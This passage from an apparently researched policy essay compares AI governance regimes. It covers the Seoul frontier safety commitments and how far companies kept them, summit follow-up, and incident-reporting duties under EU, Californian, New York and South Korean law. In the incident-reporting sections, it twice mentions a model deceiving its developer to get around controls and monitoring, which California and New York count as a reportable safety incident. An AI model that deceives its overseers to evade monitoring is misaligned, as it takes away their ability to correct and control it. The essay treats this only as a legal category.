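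According to the draft, AI governance can be coherent without all the rules becoming the same. Its tools could help officials avoid writing a new text where an existing one would do. But a diagram of connections shows only that two texts are related, not whether either one makes AI safer.

### Who compares the experiments

Experiments are useful only if someone compares the results and governments drop what fails. Suppose Country A and Country B both find that hiring programs wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants. After a year, the figure falls to 5% in Country A, which requires audits, and to 7% in Country B, which requires notices. Audits appear to have worked better, but the comparison is valid only if both countries define a wrongful rejection in the same way and nothing else changed, such as the software employers use. Someone also has to collect the figures before the rules start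 and again afterwards.

The Hiroshima framework is one of the few schemes meant to make companies' practices comparable across borders, but its first results were disappointing. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on all 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people in the AI community, and interviews. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on models. Many described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores.

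Bogen and colleagues found most answers hard to verify. Many companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The framework's designers meant to document practices, not to measure whether they worked, and the open-ended questions encouraged general answers. Companies may also resist stricter comparisons that would expose their weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the framework submitted reports. These findings are more persuasive because Kerry and Meltzer, who argued for a network of networks, helped to write them.

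Other organisations make partial comparisons. The OECD keeps a database of AI policies from more than 80 countries and publishes the Hiroshima reports. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to classify over 950 governance documents by the risks, sectors and other matters they cover. This makes it easier to see what governments have written, but not what happened afterwards.

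The UN's new bodies do not fill the gap yet. Its scientific panel warned in a preliminary report, released on 1 July, that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", but the panel could still assess which rules reduce harm if governments supplied comparable data. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Global Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue lets governments share good practices, but they are more likely to volunteer successes than failures.

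Nobody systematically compares the results of different countries' AI rules. Even *From Firms to Computation*, which favours polycentric experiments, leaves the development of standard measures to future work.

No shared authority can end a failed experiment either. Each government can change its own rules, and some do so quickly, but often before they have any results. Colorado's first AI Act never applied, so other states can learn from it about lobbying and lawsuits, but not about whether it would have reduced discrimination. A small scheme in Singapore is more encouraging. The government matches companies with outside testers, and after many companies joined, it added a programme to accredit the testers. The strong demand shows that companies found the scheme useful, but it doesn't yet show that the scheme prevented harm.

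### When the weakest rules affect everyone

Separate experiments are easiest to defend when a failure stays local. If Country B's notices do not stop unfair hiring, applicants in B suffer, but Country A can avoid the same mistake. But if one government fails to stop a model from helping someone spread a virus, people in every country could suffer.

Blomquist and colleagues use the economics of public goods to explain the difference. Some goods depend on everyone's combined effort, and others on the single best effort, such as a technical breakthrough that all countries can use. "Weakest link" goods depend on the place that does least. Disease control is an example, because an outbreak can start in one country and cross borders. Suppose nine countries have safeguards that score 9 out of 10 and a tenth country scores 2. The average is 8.3, but if the danger can come from anywhere and reach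 everyone, protection is closer to 2.

Kerry and colleagues accept that divergent rules can allow companies to move to places with lax rules, and governments to weaken their own rules to attract them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are especially hard to control. A company can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded. A strict government can therefore do little about a dangerous model that a developer released legally elsewhere.

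Defenders of separate processes can reasonably argue that few countries could be the weakest link. Most cannot build the most advanced models, so their rules on frontier development matter little to everyone else's safety. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems. This supports Roberts and colleagues' point that agreement among a few powers might be enough. Blomquist and colleagues note that powerful states can form what economists call a "privileged group", one with enough resources and self-interest to provide a public good whether or not others contribute.

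Defenders can also point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed largely through national or regional rules before international standards followed. A single global system would not necessarily raise the lowest standard. Participants at the expert meeting worried that harmonisation would gradually weaken rules to the level the least strict countries would accept, and wanted governments to remain free to set stricter ones.

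The reply is weaker than it looks. The small group of states with the most advanced AI could solve the problem, but they are also strategic rivals, which makes them one of the hardest groups to bring together. Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers can speed up a race between them. Kerry and colleagues described cooperation between the United States and China in early 2025 as tentative and narrow.

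The group may also grow. Kerry and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a model in January 2025 that seemed competitive with leading American ones on some tests, despite US controls on the most powerful chips. If more developers can build on open models with modest resources, more governments' rules will affect everyone's safety. The argument for separate rules would still hold for hiring programs, but for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, it would depend on a growing number of governments all enforcing adequate safeguards.

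## Do declarations change what governments and companies do?

A summit declaration might persuade governments and companies to do something they would otherwise have put off, though it cannot force anyone to adopt a safeguard. One way to find out is to follow specific promises. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and governments planned to work out shared thresholds for those risks, both by the Paris summit in February 2025. Most of the companies published something, but the governments' plan lapsed.

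### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, and there are now 20 signatories.

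Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework had to explain how the company would assess a model's risks, what threshold would make a risk intolerable, and how the company would keep the model below that threshold. If no safeguard could keep it there, the company would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

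Suppose a developer decides that a model would be intolerable if it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer tests each new model for this ability. If a model comes close, the developer adds filters and guards the model's trained parameters against theft. If testers keep getting past the filters, the developer shelves the model.

The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly, and the companies can withhold some commercially sensitive details. The thresholds were supposed to match any relevant international agreements the companies' home governments had joined, which would have made the governments' own work on thresholds useful.

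### How many kept the promise

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. The March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve, and METR still counted twelve in December. Two of them came from companies that had signed after the summit, Nvidia and the start-up Magic.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the remaining eight signatories as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the eight include all three Chinese signatories.

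The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies, grading nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven had signed at Seoul, and two of those, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline.

Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), which runs a "Seoul Commitment Tracker", reported just after the Paris summit that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. Companies could define thresholds in other ways, so a framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise.

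It is also hard to hold companies to their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They consider it a more serious problem that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

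According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped the most demanding part of their Seoul commitments, the pledge to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The Seoul text contains no such condition, although the companies could point to its clause letting their approaches evolve. The institute is an advocacy group, and one of its 37 indicators for rating companies is whether a company's people endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. But because the companies published their frameworks, readers can compare the old and new versions themselves.

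### What the summit added

The first safety framework was published in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the time of the summit, so it mostly recorded what they were doing. At most, the summit prompted the other nine frameworks, and some of those companies might have copied the first three anyway.

The timing suggests that the summit did make a difference. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by independent experts that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. METR had already counted twelve by March, so these companies must have published theirs within about three months, around the Paris deadline. METR's count stayed at twelve for the rest of the year. If companies had simply been copying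 one another, a few more would probably have followed.

Signatories also faced some pressure before the deadline. In November 2024, the British safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held a conference where signatories shared detailed updates on their frameworks. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues describe it in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* as a checkpoint before the Paris summit, though they work with GovAI and so have an interest in thinking that the conference mattered.

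At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to let the government test their models before release, but the promise had no deadline. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### From company promise to law

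The EU and California have since written the idea of a safety framework into their rules for powerful models, the EU in its code of practice for general-purpose AI and California in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | "Safety framework" | "Safety and Security Framework" | "Frontier AI framework" |
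| Who must receive it | The public, with some details withheld | The AI Office, without redactions | The public, on the developer's website |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company, with outside input | The company, but they must be measurable | The company |
| Duty to follow it | A voluntary promise | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | A legal duty |

Similar wording doesn't prove that lawmakers took the idea from Seoul, because they could have taken it directly from the companies. The best evidence comes from people who worked on the texts.

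The EU's AI Act required the code's drafters to take "international approaches" into account. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats this duty and gives standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standards bodies as examples. The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025), tells companies to consider risk information from the international network of those institutes, which grew out of the summits, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose.

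*From Code to Compliance* (2025), a policy brief by Prović, who works at the EU's AI Office, and Lisa Soder, describes the code as building directly on a consensus that includes the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process. But it also compares the code's framework to the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic "have already drawn up". The recitals of the code's final Safety and Security chapter and its commitment on frameworks don't mention Seoul. In their closing statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs credit feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, but they don't mention Seoul either.

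Seoul was probably one of several sources for the code, but the drafters demanded much more of companies. Companies have to review their frameworks at least once a year and record any failure to follow them. The Seoul signatories promised to adhere to their frameworks, but they didn't agree to report every lapse to a regulator.

The evidence for a link between Seoul and California is weaker. In 2024, the year of the Seoul summit, State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that Wiener's next bill, SB 53, "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The legislature also cited the report in the law's opening findings, which appear in AGORA's *California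 SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Seoul's influence, if any, was therefore indirect. The experts favoured alignment with leading safety practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and by 2025 those practices included the frameworks companies had published for Paris. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls SB 53 an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into something the public can monitor and enforce. But the law also protects whistleblowers, which was another of the experts' priorities and is not part of the Seoul commitments.

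People who worked on more than one of these texts may have carried ideas between them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) and a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU code's sections on transparency and copyright. Scott Singer, the California report's other lead writer, also worked on the 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues about the future of the summits. These overlaps don't show which ideas, if any, were borrowed.

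New York's RAISE Act draws more on California's SB 53 than on the Seoul commitments. The influence ran both ways. SB 53 resembled a bill that New York's legislature had already passed, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, and New York later moved its final text closer to California's. The two states now define a "critical safety incident" by the same four events, one of which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nothing in the Seoul commitments is that specific. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the two state laws all call for risk assessment, risk mitigation and some public disclosure. They could overlap because the code and the state laws drew on Seoul, or equally because all four drew on the companies'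 first frameworks.

### The thresholds governments did not set

At Seoul, governments planned risk thresholds that would have determined when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The training thresholds in the EU and South Korea do not determine this.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' ambition to propose shared thresholds as a commitment, but governments adopted no such thresholds in Paris. Transformer's commentary *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complains that the summit ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". The New Delhi signatories did not revive the plan.

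The French hosts of the Paris summit widened the agenda to five tracks, including culture and the future of work, and invited about 90 countries. Dennis and colleagues warned before the summit that this could dilute the focus on safety. The United States also had a new president by then, and the summits had no permanent staff to remind ministers what they had planned.

Companies therefore set their own thresholds, and these differ. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, as METR quotes it, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same test result could cross only one of these thresholds. The EU's code and SB 53 both let each developer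 choose its own thresholds, though the EU's code requires at least one of a developer's risk levels to be higher than any its model has reached.

### What has become of the New Delhi initiatives

The initiatives attached to the New Delhi Declaration are hard to follow up because no government promised to contribute anything by a particular date. Developers had a deadline for submitting tools to the Trusted AI Commons, but the call could attract submissions without anyone using the tools. There is little public evidence so far that governments have changed their policies because of the Commons, the charter or the playbooks.

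Governments made more specific announcements of their own at the summit. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes two American programmes. The Tech Corps, a version of the Peace Corps, would provide technical help with AI, and the other programme would connect foreign companies with American AI products. The United States could have launched both without the declaration.

### How the series' own advisers judge it

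The most detailed assessment is by Velasco and colleagues, who want the summits to continue. In January 2025, they credited the series with the Bletchley declaration, the company commitments, the scientific report on AI safety and the creation of national safety institutes. They also thought the summits had strengthened the position of safety teams within AI companies, and that regular meetings helped because promises made at one summit were due by the next.

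These authors know the summits well, and some had a stake in them. Yoshua Bengio chaired the scientific report that governments had commissioned. He and Markus Anderljung also helped to draft the EU code, so the memo's claim that the code builds on summit commitments is informed by inside knowledge but is not independent. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop for the memo, and two authors worked at Google DeepMind, which is owned by a company that signed at Seoul. The authors call the memo a practical guide, not academic research, and not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

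One concern was that the early summits had depended on hosts who could organise quickly and knew a great deal about AI safety, and that future hosts might lack that ability and knowledge. The proposed solution had two tracks, one for a core group of countries with advanced AI and another for a wider group interested in its benefits. Three successive hosts would plan the agenda together, and officials would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

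In July 2026, Velasco and a partly different group of co-authors, still including Bengio, published a follow-up, *One Year Later*. It welcomed the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi and the choice of hosts up to 2028. But hosts still set their own agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc, which the paper argued limited the summits' long-term effect on policy. It repeated the call for two tracks and a more durable secretariat.

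Their view of informality had changed. In 2025 they considered it a strength that the summits could meet regularly without a formal structure. The gaps between meetings have since grown from six months to nine months and then a year, and the two most recent hosts moved the agenda away from frontier safety. What happened to the shared thresholds supports the authors' diagnosis. However, a secretariat could only have kept the thresholds on the agenda, and governments would still have had to agree on them.

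### Who keeps count

Most tracking so far has covered companies. METR lists their frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored them, and the Future of Life Institute regrades the leading developers about twice a year. The Midas Project checked the signatories against everything they promised in Seoul. Governments signed the declarations but have had much less scrutiny.

Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits to become the main place for tracking progress on the company commitments, but that has not happened. After New Delhi, the Partnership on AI offered to do part of this tracking. In *Building Momentum*, it promised to track commitments from all four summits and to use two UN meetings in 2026 to discuss progress.

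Outside observers have followed the G7 for much longer. Researchers at the University of Toronto count its commitments, and *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that 47% of those made at the June 2025 summit were on digital matters. Counting the commitments in the New Delhi Declaration would be difficult, because researchers would first have to decide whether taking note of a voluntary charter is a commitment.

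### Why some promises last

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. A fair test would compare similar companies, only some of which had the chance to sign at Seoul. But companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning a framework gave up the least by signing.

The nine companies assessed by the Future of Life Institute allow a rough comparison. Five of the seven signatories have published a safety framework, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have not. Signing may explain this pattern, but nationality fits it almost as well, since none of the three Chinese companies has published a framework, including Z.ai, which signed. Signing also made no visible difference to four companies' grades for the quality of their safety frameworks. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D−, while Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did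 not, both received an F.

Companies and governments had the same deadline, the Paris summit, but the companies did better, probably because each could keep its promise alone. OpenAI did not need Meta's consent to publish a framework, and companies without one had three examples to copy. Shared thresholds required 27 governments and the EU to agree on something that none of them had done before.

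Governments can keep a joint promise when they give the work to someone specific. The scientific report they commissioned at Bletchley Park was a clear product with a named chair, and the experts could finish it without negotiating a common policy. An interim version appeared at Seoul and the full report in time for Paris, though Transformer complains that the organisers there relegated it to a side event.

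Companies are also more likely to keep commitments that demand less of them. They have been more willing to publish a document than to keep an unconditional promise to stop. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found a similar pattern in earlier voluntary commitments. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, which outsiders can't easily check.

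Laws may now be doing more than the summits to get companies to maintain the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observes that five of the companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Mistral will be a test, because it missed the Seoul deadline without penalty but has also signed the EU's code. If its models are powerful enough to count as systemic risks, it must give the AI Office a framework, and the Commission can now fine developers that neglect their duties.

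## Do the separate rules conflict, and what does that cost?

Companies that train powerful models must now follow laws in the EU, South Korea and some American states. How much trouble this causes depends on the kind of fragmentation they face. A company can report to many bodies and meet many different requirements without any two rules conflicting. Researchers have counted AI rules and compared their subjects on a large scale, but finding conflicts is slower because someone has to read two rules together and judge whether one company could follow both.

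### Counting texts and requirements

By June 2024, Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation, had recorded more than 600 developments in AI regulation and enforcement since January 2021. The *Aiming for AI Interoperability* report cites a separate dataset of about 1,600 AI-related standards from four standards bodies. Companies therefore have a great deal to read, but most standards are voluntary, and these totals don't measure how much the texts differ.

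Digital Policy Alert also compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. Its analysts broke each one into individual requirements, sorted these into 74 types and found 744 uses of them. Only data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation appeared in all seven jurisdictions, while more than a third of the types appeared in only one or two.

The analysts also linked each requirement to one of the OECD's AI principles. Governments used six policy areas to carry out the principle on human rights and fairness, and six for the one on safety. One government might pursue fairness through design standards for developers and another through consumer law. Jobin and colleagues had found that people who agreed on a principle meant different things by it, and governments evidently turn shared principles into different duties too.

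The same project's larger November 2026 study covers 84 laws in 19 jurisdictions, 935 requirements and nine international frameworks. Domestic laws and international texts both deal with transparency and risk assessment, but some domestic duties have no international counterpart. These include registering a system, obtaining a licence, keeping operations in the country and identifying users.

These gaps probably exist because governments license companies or make them open local offices to control what happens on their own territory, and neither requirement would serve much purpose in a voluntary international code. More ambitious summit declarations might therefore not fill them.

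A duty without an international counterpart can still be easy to follow alongside other countries' rules. If Country A requires Orrin to register its hiring program and Country B does not, Orrin registers in A. If ten countries require registration, Orrin has to register ten times, which is tedious but possible.

Rules on local operations and user identification are more likely to conflict. Suppose country A requires every chatbot provider to check its users' identity documents, while country B forbids providers to collect documents they don't need. A provider can comply with both only by running two versions of the service. It also has to know which country each user is in, which is harder without checking documents.

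### Why matching topics can hide different duties

Counts like these depend on how researchers label a requirement. Suppose A and B both require Orrin to disclose technical documentation. In A, Orrin sends the regulator a 200-page file before it sells the program. In B, it publishes a two-page summary once a year. A researcher who records only the topic will count this as agreement, although neither document would satisfy the other country.

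A researcher who sorts rules by area of law could also make the opposite error and count similar requirements as different. For example, if A's transparency law and B's consumer law both require Orrin to tell applicants that a program ranked them, the same notice might satisfy both.

Even rules with identical wording can impose different duties. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes how the European Commission recommended in 2011 that a material count as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres. But laboratories had no validated way to count the particles, and those using different techniques classified the same material differently. Researchers, companies and regulators then had to develop common methods through a project called NanoDefine. AI regulators could run into the same problem if two of them required hiring programs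 to be 95% accurate but tested them on different groups of applicants.

Comparisons of AI laws also leave out much of the law that companies must obey. The Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026) notes that employment and anti-discrimination law may govern an automated hiring system even where no AI statute applies. Two countries with identical AI laws could still impose different duties on Orrin.

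### Can different rules give the same protection?

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that differences in the rules would matter less if the results were the same. Their argument covers four groups of governments: the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. They work on a Cambridge University project that aims to challenge the idea of an AI arms race, and the MacArthur Foundation funded the study.

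The researchers collected 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model helped with the first round of coding. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped which themes each forum mentioned at least eight times. Ten themes reached that threshold in all four forums, including gender equality, education, work and climate policy.

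Turobov and colleagues conclude that the forums agree on which problems to solve but use different tools. Their main example is bias. APEC recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out a system under a regulator's supervision. ASEAN wants companies that deploy AI to have safeguards against discriminatory decisions. The African Union has promised to reduce inequalities that AI might worsen, and the G20 wants training data from many languages and cultures. They write that "the safety outcome is the same" for all four approaches.

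But the documents record only what officials recommended or promised, so they can't support a claim about outcomes. The study contains no measurements of bias before and after anyone acted. The APEC passage says only that sandboxes "can offer a balanced solution". Turobov and colleagues write that ASEAN "mandates" the safeguards, but the ASEAN passage comes from its voluntary guide on AI governance and says "should". A company in an ASEAN country could ignore the guide completely without changing the study's result.

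The agreement on themes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eight mentions is a low threshold for collections of 71 to 99 documents. Some of the agreement came from the same officials taking part in more than one forum, because seven ASEAN countries belong to APEC and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023.

*Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the study, describes the forums as representing 62% of the world's economy. That is APEC's share, and APEC includes the United States and China, whose rivalry the forums are supposed to be moving beyond.

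The claim of functional equivalence is weakest on data. Turobov and colleagues say that APEC and the G20 favour the free flow of data across borders, while ASEAN and the African Union want more local control. They accept that nobody could merge the two approaches into one framework, but still call them functionally equivalent because each solves its own members' problem. This loosens the definition, because the two groups aren't seeking the same protection. Almost any two policies would then be equivalent, as long as each suited the government that chose it.

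Turobov and colleagues answer the complaint that these frameworks have no enforcement by arguing that training officials and companies can achieve more than penalties that exist only on paper. This is reasonable, since a country without qualified inspectors can't run complex safety checks, whatever its law requires. But they give no compliance rates for either approach. They also admit that when each forum designs rules for its own problems, the results may be incompatible.

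The best argument for separate rules concerns people whom ordinary regulation does not reach. Very small businesses, many of them informal, provide work for about 117 million people in ASEAN countries. A rule that relies on a company's legal department will do little for a street vendor whose payment app uses AI to set a credit limit. Regulators there may need to regulate the app itself, and a rule quite different from the EU's might protect the vendor better than a copy of it.

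EU data protection law shows what a serious test of equivalence involves. Before the European Commission lets companies send personal data freely to another country, it examines that country's laws, its regulators and the remedies available to people there to decide whether the protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Judges can review the decision, and the EU's highest court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020 that the Commission had found adequate.

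An AI regulator could similarly give the same set of test applications to hiring programs approved under A's rules and under B's rules. Without such evidence, functional equivalence is a hypothesis, though it can help officials decide what to test.

### One incident under four laws

Incident reporting is a good place to compare actual duties, because the EU and several other jurisdictions regulate it. Suppose that a developer called Halden has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the thresholds in the EU, California, New York and South Korea, and that all four laws apply. In March 2027, intruders steal the model's trained parameters and use the stolen copy to attack water plants in all four places, permanently destroying control systems and killing several people.

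Under the EU's AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) explains, a failure involving an AI system counts as a "serious incident" if it causes, even indirectly, any of four kinds of harm. These are death or grave damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on the water plants fits at least two of these categories.

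California and New York both use the term "critical safety incident" and list the same four events: theft of a model's parameters, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; and the kind of deception by a model described earlier. Halden's case is clearly on the list.

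South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, requires developers of very large models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act itself does not define a safety incident or set a specific deadline for reporting one.

| Jurisdiction | What Halden must report | Deadline | Recipient |
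|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A serious incident, defined by the harm it leads to | Without undue delay; under the voluntary code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 10 days for a death | The AI Office and national authorities |
| California | A critical safety incident, defined by four events | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
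| New York | A critical safety incident, defined by the same four events | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| South Korea | The results of its safety measures, including its system for handling incidents | None in the statute for a single incident | The Ministry of Science and ICT |

If Halden establishes all the facts at noon on a Monday and people are still in danger, it must alert an authority in California by noon on Tuesday. Its report to the EU is due on Wednesday and its report to New York on Thursday. The full report to California can wait until the following week. These duties add work but don't conflict, because Halden could send everything on Tuesday. None of the four laws punishes early reporting or forbids a company to tell other regulators.

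The reporting rules could conflict with other laws. A government might order Halden to keep the attack secret during a criminal investigation, or a privacy law might forbid it to send victims' records abroad. Halden could often solve the privacy problem by leaving out the names. A secrecy order would be harder to deal with, because Halden might have to break either the order or a reporting deadline.

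The deadlines may also start at different times, because Halden may discover the theft weeks before it learns that anyone used the copy in an attack. A lawyer could also argue about whether a stolen model running inside the attackers' own software is an "AI system", the term in the EU's definition.

Different facts would make the laws diverge more. Suppose that instead of a theft, Halden's staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California and New York would require a report even though nobody has been hurt. The EU probably would not count this as a serious incident, because its definition requires harm.

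Suppose instead that an employer in the EU uses a hiring program built on the model, and it illegally rejects women. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, this could count as a serious incident in the EU because it breaches fundamental rights. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, where a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

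These differences are manageable for Halden's lawyers but a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn from the reports, because the EU and California would be counting different things.

### Uncertainty inside a single regime

Some of the difficulty comes from the EU's own rules. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the deadline depends on how severe the incident is, as shown in Springlex's copy of the text, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. Article 55 has a separate reporting duty for providers of models with systemic risk. If Orrin built its hiring program on Halden's model, one failure could require both companies to report, each under a different article.

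In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidelines on the first duty. It noted that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", which other EU laws define in several ways for their own sectors. DLA Piper adds that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. In its call for feedback, the Commission asked companies for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting regimes.

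The draft didn't cover the reporting duty for models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies with both duties to align their procedures where they can and to consult the EU's code of practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers that sign the code commit to tracking and documenting relevant information throughout a model's life, reporting it without undue delay and correcting the problem. The code also sets the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Developers that haven't signed have only the Act's more general wording to follow.

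Halden might therefore spend more on working out what the EU's rules mean than on sending a second report to New York. It would still have that cost under a single global AI law if legislators drafted it badly.

California's law can reduce duplicate reporting by letting a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal rule as at least substantially equivalent. The provision covers only federal rules, so a report to New York or Brussels would not satisfy California's requirement.

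### How often rules really conflict

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes the world's AI regimes as conflicting as well as divergent. The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) published it in November 2025, with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. The paper includes a helpful test of whether regulations are compatible. Countries that trade by shipping container can have different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road, as long as none of them requires a container that doesn't fit on the others' ships and trains.

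The report's examples of conflict don't pass this test. One is a healthcare algorithm that complies with the EU's strict data rules and "may violate US state laws permitting broader biometric data collection". But a company can collect less data than a law permits without breaking it. Another is a supposed clash between China's security reviews for AI exports and Canada's "emphasis on ethical innovation", which isn't a rule that anyone could break.

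In the third example, the report contrasts the EU, which it says requires outside assessments of high-risk systems, with the UK and the United States, which favour self-audits. This overstates the EU requirement, since the AI Act lets providers themselves assess most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring programs. Even where the Act does require an outside assessor, a company can hire one for the EU and audit itself elsewhere, so the rules differ but don't conflict.

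Rules on content come closer to conflicting. A chatbot for the public in mainland China has to avoid political content that users elsewhere expect to discuss. A developer could legally sell the same restricted chatbot in Europe, because the AI Act doesn't require chatbots to discuss Chinese politics, but would probably lose customers to less restricted competitors. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to build two versions, even though both sets of rules allow them to sell one.

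Data laws are the most likely source of strict conflicts. Digital Policy Alert observes that companies already struggle with different national rules on data transfers, and warns that AI could multiply the problem because governments can differ in every policy area that AI touches. Turobov and colleagues quote an African Union framework that describes data sovereignty as the view that a state should control data "generated in or passing through" its national internet infrastructure. If A and B both wrote this view into law, each could claim control over a file created in A and sent through B, and Orrin could face orders both to keep and to delete it.

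Such cases are possible, but the published comparisons mostly count topics or list differences, so they give no reliable estimate of how often the rules conflict. The incident example suggests that at least reporting duties can be combined. It is much weaker evidence about duties that control where data goes or what a model may output.

### What the differences cost

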